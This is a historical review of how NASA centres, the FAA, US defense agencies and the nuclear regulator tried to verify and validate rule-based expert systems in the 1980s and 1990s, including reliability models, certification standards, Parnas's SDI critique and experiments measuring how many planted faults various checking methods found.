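Four NASA centers studied how to verify and validate expert systems in the late 1980s, and each took a different approach. The Johnson Space Center in Houston proposed panels of experts. The Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland built checks into a plan for managing development. The Dryden Flight Research Facility in California, then part of the Ames Research Center, applied the steps it used to clear experimental aircraft for flight. Researchers at the Langley Research Center in Virginia thought that no existing method was good enough for a system on which lives depended, and wanted mathematical proof. A contractor studied the question for the FAA.

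### Panels and training in Houston

Culbert and colleagues wanted the panels that reviewed NASA's procedures for flying missions, known as flight techniques, to check expert systems' rules as well. According to Gilstrap, the members would be subject specialists, users, and managers responsible for the system. They would take part throughout development as well as in inspections. Gilstrap noted that this approach relied more on people's skills than on tests.

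A review panel can recognize a false rule, which a static check usually can't, but it is less likely to notice that two true rules interact badly. Sally Johnson, at NASA's Langley Research Center, saw this weakness in walkthroughs, where reviewers read a program together but look at each piece of knowledge separately and find the interactions hard to picture.

The Houston center also had to decide which written standards to apply. Kelley and colleagues found that 34 of the space station program's 50 verification requirements posed no special problem for an expert system, so they recommended adapting the existing standards instead of writing separate ones. Engineers often can't tell where an expert system ends and conventional software begins, and a project that starts as rules may become ordinary code.

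The center then worked with IBM for three years to train developers. French and colleagues describe a four-day workshop that covered more than fifty techniques, with worksheets and examples for the most useful. Students liked it, but when the team contacted a small sample several weeks later, they most often answered that they had not yet had a chance to use what they had learned. The team therefore joined two projects.

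The first was the Bus Loss Smart System, which helped flight controllers diagnose electrical failures on the space shuttle. A bus is a shared line that distributes power to several pieces of equipment. The system's developers ran simulated missions and about ten special cases, and considered testing finished if the system passed them all. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, passing them would only have put an upper limit of 26 percent on the failure rate.

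French and colleagues helped the developers write requirements and persuaded them to adopt statistical testing. The tests would include at least one failure of every bus, and the testers would record errors by severity and operating time. A reliability model would then turn the record into an estimate of the system's quality. The model that Rushby recommended for such work in 1988 assumes that the failure rate falls in a straight line as failures occur and programmers repair the faults behind them:

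λ = λ₀ (1 − μ / ν)

Here λ₀ is the initial failure rate, μ is the number of failures so far, and ν is the total number expected. In Rushby's example, a program starts at 10 failures per hour of processor time and is expected to fail 100 times in all. After 50 failures, the rate is 5 per hour. After 10 hours, it is 3.68 per hour, and another 90 hours would bring it to about one failure in 2,200 hours. The rate falls this quickly because the model assumes that every fault is equally likely to show up. In the data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the remaining faults took longer and longer to find, so the model could easily have overstated the shuttle program's reliability.

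The estimate was never produced. The team's engagement ended at the stage of draft requirements and a draft design, before formal testing began, and the developers apparently did not keep following the plan very well. The second project was to decide which space station prototypes could become operational tools. None was assessed for correctness, mainly because the station's design had changed.

French and colleagues called the results "moderately successful at best". They thought six to eight months with each project had been too short. They also found that the projects had no defined and enforced process, so nobody could officially adopt the new methods or make developers keep using them. Mission control did certify applications, but few of the flight controllers' own programs had been certified, and their makers regarded them as prototypes. NASA's experience supports the circle that Green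 and Keyes described, because the developers now had methods and help but still had no customer insisting on the result.

Researchers also wanted better evidence about the checking tools. *Expert system verification and validation study. ES V/V guidelines/workshop conference summary* proposes collecting developers' experiences with real systems and testing each tool on expert systems that contain known or deliberately planted errors.

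### Risk and requirements at Goddard

Goddard's methodology divided a project into five stages of five steps each. In each stage, the team worked on the largest remaining risk, so the first prototype tested whether the project was possible and later ones dealt with smaller uncertainties. The methodology included tests to check that each stage was complete, but its designers had put off the question of verification and validation.

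Gilstrap's paper, based on a study of how to fill this gap, lists the planned changes:

- Requirements would become mandatory for projects where a failure would be especially serious.
- Any project with requirements would have to plan verification and validation, with a formal test plan.
- Critical projects would have to analyze which automated testing tools they needed, and would get guidance on the cost of building them alongside the expert system.
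- Developers would get a checklist of special tests, matched to the type of rules, engine and programming language.

The project manager and the engineer who wrote the rules would still choose the tests. Gilstrap expected standards to replace the guidelines eventually, but thought there was too little experience to write them yet and that premature standards could hold the technology back. As described, the plan also had a loophole that let less critical projects skip planning verification, because they did not have to write requirements and a project without requirements did not need a verification plan.

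Gilstrap also thought it unreasonable to require an expert system to pass every test, because human specialists do not always succeed. Acceptance usually depended on the percentage of cases a system passed. This is a fair way to compare a program with a person, but it counts a minor error in diagnosis and a fatal one as equal failures.

### Qualifying a rule-based autopilot at Dryden

Duke (1988), in *Application of Flight Systems Methodologies to the Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, took a stricter view. A system that controlled something important did not have to find the best answer every time, but it must never produce a wrong one. He saw no reason to invent a new approval process for expert systems. Dryden was responsible for the safety of every vehicle that flew there, most of them one-of-a-kind research aircraft, and it already had a process:

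1. Three design reviews compare the goals with the specification, then with a first design, and finally with a detailed one.
2. Engineers analyze and test the components, then run the whole system in a simulator, where a pilot tries it for the first time.
3. In a flight readiness review, engineers from outside the project examine the design, test results and records, and can recommend more work.
4. A panel of managers and safety staff hears the project's response. The system flies only if the panel is satisfied.
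5. Flight tests expose the system to real conditions.

Staff file a report whenever a system behaves oddly. They don't fix every problem, because some are unlikely to occur in flight and others would cost too much or take too long to fix. The project must list the unfixed problems as "accepted risks" before the first flight, so that the outside reviewers can judge them.

The strictness depends on the consequences of failure:

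| Level | What a failure could cause | Simulation normally needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death, injury, danger to the public or a large financial loss | One that includes the real flight hardware, or a ground replica of the aircraft's systems |
| B | Failure of the mission | At least a real-time simulation with a pilot |
| C | Inaccurate results or wasted resources | Off-line simulation, with separate hardware tests |

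Duke wrote that, in practice, treating a system as level B was often less work than defending a rating of C. A project could also end up at level A because it was highly visible and a failure would embarrass the research program.

Duke tried the process on a ten-rule autopilot meant to hold an F-15 fighter within 50 feet of a chosen altitude. Conventional autopilots already did this well, so the task was easy to understand and check. The first version worked very well from some starting conditions and badly from many others, which Duke said was also typical of a first conventional design. After several rounds of changes, his team could state what the autopilot should do and where its limits were, and they based the specification and the tests on this. The team used prototypes to discover its requirements, as expert system developers usually did, but wrote them down before the first formal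 design review.

The ten rules also show why such a review needs to look for contradictions. One rule says that if the altitude error is positive and the predicted vertical speed is negative, the autopilot should move the stick back. Another says that if the predicted altitude error is positive and the current error is large, it should move the stick forward by a similar amount. If a positive error means the aircraft is too high, both rules apply when the aircraft is far above its target and descending but is predicted to still be too high. The first rule slows the descent and the second speeds it up, and the printed list doesn't specify which takes priority. Duke planned to have independent reviewers check the rules for consistency, and a program such as KB-Reducer could also have found the conflict.

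Testing was the larger problem. The autopilot needed at least eight tests at each combination of altitude and speed, starting from different extremes, and it controlled only one of the three axes the finished system would control. Duke calculated that if each axis needed m tests, the complete autopilot would need m³, because each test condition on one axis had to be combined with every condition on the other two. With eight tests per axis, that is 512 for each combination of altitude and speed, or 10,240 for twenty combinations, not including any tests of equipment failures.

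Designers of conventional autopilots faced similar growth, but they could do most of the testing quickly with simplified mathematical models. They needed the slow, detailed simulator only to confirm selected results. For the rule-based autopilot, such models were rudimentary or did not exist, so nearly all the tests had to run on the detailed simulator.

Duke thought the biggest obstacle might be how advocates talked about expert systems. The programs of the time generally did not learn, and he described them as complex but not unpredictable. Their developers attracted money and enthusiasm by stressing how different they were from ordinary software, but this also made a safety panel less likely to approve them for flight.

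He intended to extend the work to flight. *An American knowledge base in England* describes an expert system that Dryden's staff also built for use on the ground. The system used data sent down from a test aircraft to report the condition of the aircraft's systems to engineers. This information could improve safety without giving the program control of the aircraft.

### Langley and the search for proof

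Johnson, at NASA Langley, wrote that no credible method existed for validating highly reliable, real-time knowledge-based systems. Static checks found only the kinds of error specified in advance, and tests based on expected situations usually found only very obvious mistakes. Conventional methods might not be good enough either. At the time, the FAA had not yet certified a civil transport aircraft with digital electronics whose failure could cause a crash.

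Her group therefore wanted to establish safety before testing began and use the tests only to tune performance. It divided the research among several organizations. Lockheed was to supply the static checker, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute would look for outputs that changed sharply with small changes in the input. The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory would study response times, since some aircraft systems had deadlines of a few milliseconds. SRI International would work on proving safety properties mathematically. Johnson expected a limited set of prototype tools by the mid-1990s, but few of the projects had gone beyond a feasibility study.

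A proof needs an exact statement, and nobody could write down exactly what makes a diagnosis good. Rushby's 1988 report for Langley avoided this problem by stating desired and minimum competency separately. According to Johnson, the statement of desired competency (how well the system should perform) may have to be vague and incomplete, but the statement of minimum competency (what the system must and must not do to be safe) must be precise and comprehensive, and must grade how serious each violation would be.

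French and colleagues recommended this division to the developers of the Bus Loss Smart System. In the following invented example, a much smaller program does the same kind of job. One bus powers two devices, and the program receives three readings: whether the bus has voltage, and whether each device is running.

1. IF there is no voltage AND both devices have stopped, THEN report that the bus has failed.
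2. IF there is no voltage AND at least one device is running, THEN report a faulty voltage sensor.
3. IF there is voltage AND at least one device has stopped, THEN report a faulty device.
4. IF there is voltage AND both devices are running, THEN report no fault.

The rules give exactly one answer for each of the eight possible sets of readings, so they pass the static checks. The requirements could be:

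| Kind | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Respond within one second | Ordinary software testing |
| Minimum competency | Whenever both devices have stopped, warn that the bus may have failed | Proof, or a check of every case |
| Desired competency | Find the true cause as often as an experienced flight controller | Comparison with flight controllers on simulated failures |

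The minimum requirement applies to two of the eight cases. Rule 1 gives the warning in the case without voltage, but in the case with voltage, rule 3 reports a faulty device and doesn't mention the bus. The program therefore fails the requirement. The second case is realistic because a voltage sensor stuck at "normal" would hide the loss of the bus.

To repair it, the developer limits rule 3 to cases where exactly one device has stopped, and adds another rule:

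5. IF there is voltage AND both devices have stopped, THEN warn that the bus may have failed.

When both devices have stopped, the voltage reading is either absent or present. Rule 1 covers the first case and rule 5 covers the second, so the program always gives the warning. The proof doesn't require an estimate of how often sensors stick.

The proof does not show which explanation is right when rule 5 fires. The sensor may have stuck, or both devices may have broken separately. A specialist might decide from experience or from the order in which the readings changed. It makes sense to judge this part of the program's job by how often it does as well as the specialist. Rushby's report discusses how to make that comparison fair, including how to choose a standard, blind the judges and allow realistic amounts of time. The MYCIN study had already dealt with some of these problems.

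This division makes sense of the disagreement between Gilstrap and Duke, because one can demand 100 percent on the minimum requirements and accept a lower score on the rest. But the minimum requirements may be too weak. A program that warned about the bus whenever both devices had stopped, and produced no other output, would meet the requirement above but be nearly useless for diagnosis. The requirements can also be wrong. If both devices can fail while still appearing to run, the proof remains valid but the operator gets no warning.

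A proof about the rules also depends on the inference engine. Johnson pointed out that engines perform operations with no equivalent in ordinary logic, such as Prolog's treatment of "not", even though the rules often look like sentences in logic. She wanted SRI to define exactly what these operations meant and to build a collection of verified engines. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) continued the work by formally defining consistency and presenting two ways to specify different classes of expert system. Rushby and Crow later tried the approach on the maneuvering-unit prototype.

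### The FAA study and DO-178B

NASA could qualify its own research aircraft for flight, but civil aircraft needed FAA certification. From 1992, the main reference for civil aircraft software was DO-178B, a standard from the aviation standards body RTCA. The FAA accepted it as one way, though not the only way, to show that software met the rules. DO-178B grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, and it requires more evidence at the higher levels.

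In *Artificial intelligence and expert systems for avionics*, Harrison, Saunders and Saraceni (1993) considered what this meant for expert systems and neural networks. Their paper came from a technical report for the flight safety research branch of the FAA's technical center, and Harrison worked for a contractor, Galaxy Scientific. The paper was research and not a rule, and the FAA's list of such work, *Research Reports*, carries a notice that the reports do not represent official policy or guidance.

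Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues (2021), in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, summarize conclusions from 1993 that almost certainly come from this study. Knowledge-based systems could in general meet the objectives of DO-178B if they were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Test flights of programs that did part of a pilot's job had gone very well, and these programs were deterministic. But they would still be hard to certify, for three reasons:

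- **They could receive too many different inputs.** Testers could try only a tiny fraction of them.
- **Intermediate documents were missing.** DO-178B expects developers to trace each requirement through the design to the code, and to keep evidence from each step. A team that went straight from interviews with a specialist to a set of rules had little to show in between.
- **Qualified tools were missing.** If a developer relies on a tool instead of checking its output, DO-178B requires evidence that the tool can be trusted. This could matter for programs that checked rules or translated them into code.

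The study therefore reached a conditional yes on rule-based systems. This conclusion agreed with Duke, and with the Houston center's view that the ordinary definitions applied, but it did not reduce the practical work.

DO-178B also specifies how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. For level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision independently affects the result. In an expert system, the rules are usually data that the engine reads, so tests could cover all of the engine's code without firing most of the rules. A developer could bring the rules under these requirements by turning them into ordinary code. *An engineering approach to the use of expert systems technology in avionics* proposes a "knowledge compiler" that would do this automatically, combining the rules and the engine into a conventional program. The main reason was speed, but certification engineers would also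 be familiar with this kind of program.

Even then, the level A measure would not find every interaction between rules. The six original cooling rules have sixteen cases, and five of them are enough to satisfy it:

| Case | Situation | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low pressure, wet floor, both pumps running | Shut down |
| 8 | Low pressure, dry floor, both pumps stopped | Shut down |
| 10 | Normal pressure, wet floor, main pump running | Shut down |
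| 14 | Normal pressure, dry floor, main pump running | Carry on |
| 15 | Normal pressure, dry floor, backup pump running | Carry on |

For example, cases 8 and 14 show that the main pump affects rule 6, and cases 8 and 15 show the same for the backup pump. All five pieces of advice are sensible, but the tests miss the three cases with contradictory advice and the one with no advice. DO-178B, however, calls for tests derived from written requirements, with coverage used only to see what those tests have missed. A requirement that the operator must always get exactly one piece of advice would expose both faults, if the testers tried the right cases.

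The 1993 study was much less favorable about learning. According to Schweiger and colleagues, it predicted that "AI-based systems with learning capability are unlikely to appear in civil aircraft". This forecast fits the logic of the standard, because nobody writes the individual weights of a neural network to meet a requirement, and a system that keeps learning in service may no longer be the system the regulator approved.

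### Was an expert system ever certified for a flight-critical function?

The NASA and FAA studies name no expert system that the FAA certified for a function whose failure could cause the loss of an aircraft. They also mention no application that the agency rejected. The most likely explanation is that the FAA certified no such system.

The two closest candidates both fall short. Langley planned to fly a simple program, the Mode Control Logic Panel, on a research aircraft in the summer of 1988. Its developers designed it as a rule-based system but wrote it in C, a conventional language, and a NASA test flight would not have involved certification. The system pages of the Airbus A320 are displays that change with the situation. Schweiger and colleagues describe them as a rule-based expert system, but in a review written decades later.

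A remark from 2020 also suggests that expert systems did not start flying airliners in the 1990s. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Wes Ryan, who led the FAA's work on unmanned and pilotless technology, called Garmin Autoland the closest evidence that artificial intelligence was starting to establish a presence in new aircraft systems. An aircraft with Autoland had first received certification that May. However, Ryan was talking about new systems and may not have counted old rule-based ones.

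A firm answer is difficult because a certificate need not record that the software began as an expert system. Once a developer has translated a set of rules into C and traced each one to a written requirement, a regulator can certify the result as ordinary software.

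## How did defense agencies approach it?

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied putting sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit. Software would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets. Artificial intelligence was one of the technologies considered for these tasks.

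David Parnas, who had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative on computing. He resigned on June 28, 1985, and submitted eight essays on why nobody would be able to trust the software. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains one argument about software in general and another about rules.

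### Why Parnas distrusted rules

The general argument starts from the premise that an engineer can infer less from a few tests of software than from a few tests of older technology. In a bridge, or an amplifier operating within its normal range, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, but software doesn't guarantee this. Programmers compensate by testing and repairing software, even after delivery. Parnas wrote that programmers traveled to Navy ships by helicopter to make changes, and that trucks carrying computers used in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

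Nobody could test a missile defense realistically before a war, the war would be too short for repairs, and the enemy could change its weapons and decoys on the day of the attack. Parnas's main claim was that people could not know beforehand whether the system would work. Bowyer, in *Video Review*, quotes him as telling a debate at MIT that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed".

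Parnas's second argument was that rule-based programs depend even more on trial and error. Developers add a rule whenever they find a case that the existing rules don't handle, and he thought this usually produced a program that was poorly understood and hard to predict. A missile defense system would not encounter a real case until a war, whereas a system that diagnoses faults in trucks can encounter new cases every week.

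He also doubted that any expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at missiles in flight. If nobody could, developers had no one to interview for the rules, and testers had no specialist to check the system's answers against.

Parnas based his low opinion of rule-based programs on the ones he had examined, which handled the obvious cases and left the rest for future research. He did not show that every rule base must be developed this way. Duke's autopilot at NASA, for example, began as a prototype but later got a written specification. Parnas also admitted that engineers often cannot settle the requirements for a conventional program until they have a version to try. The argument about missing experts is harder to answer, because a better development method doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

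### The defenders' reply

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published its conclusions in December 1985 as *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The panel conceded that there could never be a full-scale test short of war, and it expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write ten million lines of code without an error. It still thought the software was feasible if the program chose the right architecture.

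The panel criticized contractors who had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as a late addition costing less than 5 percent of the total. It also found that tightly coordinating all the weapons improved performance by only about 20 percent in certain cases. It therefore proposed a looser system of battle groups that could act largely on their own. Engineers could test a small part of such a system and infer how the whole would perform.

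The panel compared this to how the United States judged its own missiles. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of those missiles to work in a war, because a malfunction in one doesn't generally cause a malfunction in another.

Shared software makes it risky to assume that battle groups fail independently. Suppose that twenty groups each have an 80 percent chance of working. If they fail independently, the chance that fewer than ten work is below one in a thousand. But if they all run the same program and fail only when it mishandles a certain decoy, all twenty fail together in one attack out of five. Tests of a single group would show the same 80 percent success rate in both cases.

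The panel saw part of this problem. It wanted different designs at several levels of the system, so that one error would not be repeated everywhere, and it asked for research on whether separate teams of programmers make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program later showed that they often do. The panel also wanted several independent simulators, and "red teams" to invent attacks to run on them. This testing would have found many faults, but only those that appeared under attacks somebody had thought of.

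*Computing for SDI* (1985), an unpublished draft from the computer files of the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy, is more optimistic. It argues that simulated environments can be more demanding than the real one, and that mathematical proofs can cover parts of the program. Its main example is AT&T's electronic switching software, which was about as long as the proposed missile defense program and worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. But AT&T had long experience of telephone calls, could repair the software in service, and had no opponent trying to defeat it, which weakens the comparison. The draft's better argument is that a defense need not be perfect to deter an attack, though this only helps if the other side believes that the defense might work.

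Neither reply defended rule-based programs. The Eastport Study Group recommended research on topics ranging from supercomputers for programmers to proofs of critical modules, but its chapter on software does not discuss expert systems. Parnas's argument about rules therefore went largely unanswered in the debate.

### Prototypes and DOD-STD-2167A

The panel did agree with expert system developers that the program should build several prototypes, expect to throw some away, and revise the specification after each. To many developers, the Defense Department's software standard, DOD-STD-2167A, seemed to require the opposite of this approach. It called for a requirements specification, a design document, source code and test reports, and people usually read it as requiring a project to finish each before starting the next.

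In *Verification and Validation of AI Software* (1992), Riemenschneider, Linden and colleagues argued that this reading was wrong. They worked for a contractor, Advanced Decision Systems, and wrote the manual for Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research center in New York State. In their view, the standard specified which documents a project must produce, but not which process it must follow. It explicitly allowed prototypes but gave no guidance on when or how to use them.

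They advised developers to draft every document in the standard's order from the start of the project and keep revising them all. The final versions should read as if the team had written the requirements first, then the specification, then the design, because an engineer who later changes the program needs to know what it must do, not how the team worked that out.

A prototype cannot replace the requirements document, even if the user is happy with it. The manual's example is a screen with a green icon. The developer may have picked green at random, but the user might have rejected any other color. Someone who later wants to change the icon cannot tell from the prototype whether the color matters. Likewise, if a rule base fires one rule before another, a maintainer needs to know whether somebody intended that order.

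This approach fits prototypes into the standard, but it can mislead a safety reviewer. If a team writes its requirements to match what the prototype already does, testing the program against them will mostly confirm that the team described the prototype accurately. Riemenschneider and colleagues knew that stated requirements could be wrong, and insisted that the real test was whether the system solved the user's problem. People can find that out about a planning tool by using it, but with a system meant for a rare emergency they face Parnas's problem again.

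The manual also includes a sample scheme, taken from the contractor's practice, for deciding how much checking a project needs. It rates about a dozen features, such as the type of contract, the deadline and the required speed, and puts the project in one of three categories. Projects in the highest category need formal testing and a full set of documents, while those in the lowest need little more than goals, plans and a schedule. The scheme does not rate the harm that a failure could cause, which NASA's Dryden facility and the nuclear guidelines both took into account. The manual advised organizations to adapt the scheme, but one that used it unchanged could have put a hazardous program in the lowest category if the deadline was easy and the customer undemanding.

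### Advice against production rules

In the manual, Riemenschneider and colleagues are much stricter about production rules, the if-then rules that an expert system fires in cycles, than about prototypes. They advise against using them when a project has a functional specification and needs strong verification and validation.

Their reason is that such rules lack two useful properties of logic, in which true premises lead only to true conclusions and new facts don't overturn old conclusions. A production rule can make any change to the working memory, so a reviewer can't rely on either property. In their view, the whole point of the design was "to encourage surprising interactions among the rules".

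For teams that used rules anyway, the manual recommends defining invariants, which are statements that must stay true no matter which rule fires. In the original cooling example, a suitable invariant is that the advice to the operator never includes both "shut down" and "carry on" at once. The reviewer can check this one rule at a time. Rule 6 adds "carry on" when the floor is dry and a pump is running. Those conditions don't rule out "shut down" already being there, so the rule could break the invariant. The reviewer finds this possible contradiction without tracing the chain from low pressure, but someone must still work out whether it can occur.

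Checking 200 rules against one invariant takes 200 such examinations, however many ways the rules can combine. The hard part is thinking of the right invariants. The revised cooling rules, for example, satisfy this one but can still give dangerous advice.

### What the contractor demonstrated

The contractor also built a tool called ASP ("A Software Planner"). Programmers write statements of what should be true at certain points in a program, and ASP checks them while the program runs. The checks are stored separately from the program, so programmers can reuse them after each change. The contractor hoped this would make validation feel more like debugging, which artificial intelligence programmers already did a lot.

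The main demonstration used a short program that counts how often a word occurs in a text. To find "sentence", which has eight letters, the program first checks the eighth character of the text. If that character isn't in the word, the program jumps ahead eight places. If it is, the program jumps just far enough to line that character up with the same letter in the word. A table holds the distance for each letter. When the program lands on an "e", the last letter of the word, it compares backward to check whether the whole word is there.

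The first trial used a text that contains the word three times:

"This sentence is an example sentence for finding the word sentence"

The program counted correctly in the first trial but miscounted in the second, which added two spaces after "This". The printed code starts filling the table at the word's second letter, so "s" keeps the default distance of 8 when it should have 7. With the extra spaces, the first character the program checks is the "s" of "sentence". It then jumps one place too far, passes the end of the word, and finds only two of the three occurrences.

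The contractor's check compares the table with a description of what it should contain. The table is wrong in both trials, so the check can expose the fault even when the final count is right. A tester who looked only at the count would have had to try the right number of spaces to find the fault.

The contractor chose the two trials so that one would succeed and the other would fail, so they illustrate the tool but do not measure how many unknown faults it would find. The program is also an ordinary search algorithm with an exact specification, so anyone can check its result by counting the word "sentence". Checking an expert system's diagnosis requires someone who knows what the diagnosis should be.

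### What translation into Ada could settle

A project that already had a rule base could also translate it into Ada, the Defense Department's standard programming language. The result would be an ordinary program, like the output of the "knowledge compiler" proposed for avionics.

The output of the earlier rules about a stopped pump and a failed corridor lamp depended on which rule the engine fired first. In Ada, the programmer writes the steps in order, so the program checks the pumps, then the lamps, and reports that the plant is ready only if no fault is on record. The order is visible in the code and stays the same on every run.

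Timing also becomes easier to check. If a program has 200 translated rules that take at most 5 microseconds each, one pass through them takes at most 1 millisecond, and a program that never needs more than ten passes finishes within 10 milliseconds.

Translating the rules into Ada does not establish that they are right. The Ada program still treats a failed lamp in the corridor as a fault and withholds the message that the plant is ready. Comparing its output with that of the original rule base can reveal mistakes in the translation, but not a wrong rule that both versions contain. The specialist, who is the person most likely to notice a wrong rule, may also find the Ada version harder to read.

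### Guidelines shared with the nuclear regulator

Rome Laboratory and the NRC both published the same guidelines by another contractor, SoHaR. The laboratory's edition is Hecht, Hecht and colleagues (1994), *Verification and Validation Guidelines for High Integrity Systems*. The NRC's edition, Hecht, Hecht and colleagues (1995), came out in March, the same month as SAIC's guidelines for expert systems, but it has no section on expert systems. The guidelines mainly cover the digital systems that shut down a reactor, and the nuclear industry was not proposing to use rule bases for that job.

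According to Hecht and colleagues in the Air Force edition, the Defense Department usually paid a separate organization to check the software on major defense projects alongside the developer, starting with the requirements. This could catch mistakes earlier than the nuclear industry's approach, in which the developer paid for the checking and nearly always used its own staff, and the NRC then accepted or rejected the result.

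Hecht and colleagues also found the problem of interacting conditions outside rule-based systems. In one set of failure data, the leading cause was software that could not handle several rare conditions occurring close together. They recommended tests that combine such conditions. They found no generally applicable data linking a verification method, or the money spent on it, to the reliability of the finished system. Their advice for limiting the risk included keeping the safety-critical part "extremely simple and well isolated", a requirement few expert systems could have met.

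## How many faults did the methods find in experiments?

Hecht and colleagues found no data linking a verification method to the reliability of a finished system. A few groups measured something simpler, which was how many of the faults in a rule base a method could find. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, counted only five such studies. Two looked for existing faults in real systems. In the other three, researchers planted the faults, so they knew how many each method had missed.

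### Real faults in finished systems

NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit had two redundant control systems, one for each side of the backpack. The fault-diagnosis prototype that Rushby and Crow examined compared the commands sent to the thrusters with those the astronaut's hand controls should have produced. If the commands differed, the prototype put the unit into a backup mode, tested both sides and reported which one had failed. The prototype had 104 rules. Its developers meant it only as a demonstration and had not tested it exhaustively.

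Rushby and Crow read the rules, ran a checking utility that came with the rule language, and tried thousands of test cases. They listed eleven errors. Seven came from static analysis, and five of these were typing slips, confusing names or facts that no rule used. Tests exposed three more serious errors:

- When the astronaut gave no command, the program ran forever.
- When it received more than one command at once, it reported that everything was working without testing anything.
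- In some cases it reported a "coupled" failure, involving both sides, before it had tested the second side.

Rushby and Crow found the remaining error when they tried to verify by hand that the program carried out its steps in the right order. They couldn't reconcile the rules with what the program did, even though its answers were largely correct. The program worked only because the engine happened to give priority to rules that appeared earlier in the file, which the language's documentation explicitly did not guarantee. When the recovery rules came before the testing rules, the program declared a faulty side good without testing it. Tests of the original file on the same engine could not have revealed this error.

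Rushby and Crow also rewrote most of the program in about 100 lines of BASIC, compared with 1,467 lines for the corresponding 97 rules. They concluded that the task was a fixed procedure that had never needed an expert system, so the study is limited evidence about systems that do harder tasks. The errors had not been planted, so no one knows how many remain.

Preece and Shinghal checked the same prototype, along with four other systems, using COVER, the tool that follows chains of rules. COVER reported ten redundancies in the prototype, but no contradictions, cycles or missing rules. It therefore did not detect the endless run or the missing response to simultaneous commands, both of which testing had found. Lockheed also ran its EVA tools on the prototype, according to *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems*.

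The other four systems had between 150 and 550 rules. All five had passed their developers' tests and been delivered to users, yet COVER found genuine errors in each. In a health-care planning system for Britain's health service, one rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another marked every question about the patient's home, including "going home", as irrelevant for homeless patients. The system could therefore reach two incompatible answers for the same patient.

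The checks that needed the least computation were the most useful. They look for conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses and inputs that no rule uses, and they usually found real errors. Subsumed rules, cycles and missing rules were more often intentional. Preece and Shinghal's results show that COVER was worth running on a system that had already been tested, but they don't show how many errors it missed, because COVER was not compared with any other method.

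### Planted faults in a 41-rule system

Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai, in *Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, did compare methods. At the University of Minnesota, they planted faults in a system that diagnosed problems in chip manufacturing. Some faults imitated mistakes in the specification, some imitated mistakes in the design, and the rest imitated mistakes made while writing the rules. Preece gives the share that each method found:

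| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based testing | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based testing | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Testing found more faults than the checker at every stage. Function-based tests were best at finding mistakes in the specification and design, and structure-based tests were best at finding mistakes in the rules themselves. This is expected, because a test derived from a rule that faithfully implements a bad design is unlikely to reveal the design's flaws.

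Two features of the study favored testing. The system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible with an industrial one. The checker was also very basic and could only compare rules in pairs, so it would have missed the contradiction in the cooling example. The study is a good reason not to rely on a checker of that kind, but it is weak evidence about stronger ones. It also didn't report which faults more than one method had found, so it is unclear whether the checker found any that the tests missed.

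### Twenty people and two reactor programs

SAIC's experiment for the NRC and EPRI measured how much tools for checking expert systems helped their users. Over three days, twenty participants looked for planted faults in two real nuclear expert systems, a procedure tracker for boiling water reactors and a safety assessment program for pressurized water reactors. The participants came from three utilities, the NRC's technical training center, the University of Maryland, the contractor EG&G Idaho and SAIC itself.

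Miller and colleagues assigned ten people to each system and trained them all in four methods, which they used one after another. In some methods, they matched written requirements to parts of the knowledge base, and in others they inspected it directly for errors. Half of each group worked by hand, while the other half also had results from checking tools.

One of the tools was VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER. The other, MetaCheck, did not exist as a working program. The researchers simulated the results of a more advanced checker, using what Miller and colleagues call supplemental engineering information about the two systems. Preece reports the outcome:

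- People with a tool found almost twice as many faults as people without one.
- They took 18 percent less time.
- They raised half as many false alarms.
- Groups using VERITE found 59 percent of the planted faults, and groups using MetaCheck found 69 percent.

These figures imply that manual inspection found roughly a third of the faults. That is a poor result for what was the most common way of checking an expert system, at least among developers of business systems.

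The tools gave a large and consistent advantage in detection, speed and false alarms. But only five people worked on each system with tools and five without, so one unusually good engineer could have noticeably shifted a group's score. MetaCheck's 69 percent shows what people could do with such results in front of them, but somebody would still have had to write a program to produce them. VERITE's 59 percent is therefore the better guide to what a utility could have expected at the time. The experiment did not include dynamic tests, so it doesn't show whether a utility with limited money should have spent it on checkers or on testing.

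### Seventy-seven faults in a satellite battery system

The most informative study, *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, compared two static tools with a testing tool on GIBUS, a realistically sized system of 207 rules. Electronique Serge Dassault had developed GIBUS for the European Space Agency to monitor the batteries that power low-orbit satellites in the Earth's shadow and to advise operators on how to manage them. The advice mattered because draining a battery too far shortens its life and, in extreme cases, can produce hydrogen and destroy the satellite.

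GIBUS had already been through validation, so few of its original faults remained. Different people therefore planted new ones independently in three copies, without considering what the tools could detect. The researchers kept an unaltered copy as the reference version. They then ran three tools on each faulty copy:

- **SACCO**, a static consistency checker, looked for problems such as duplicate rules, subsumed rules, cycles and illegal values.
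- **A simple completeness checker** looked at whether each rule and data item served as an input, an output or a step in between, and compared this with the role it was supposed to have.
- **SYCOJET** generated test inputs intended to fire a chosen share of the rules. Its largest set had 38 cases and was expected to fire 46 percent of them.

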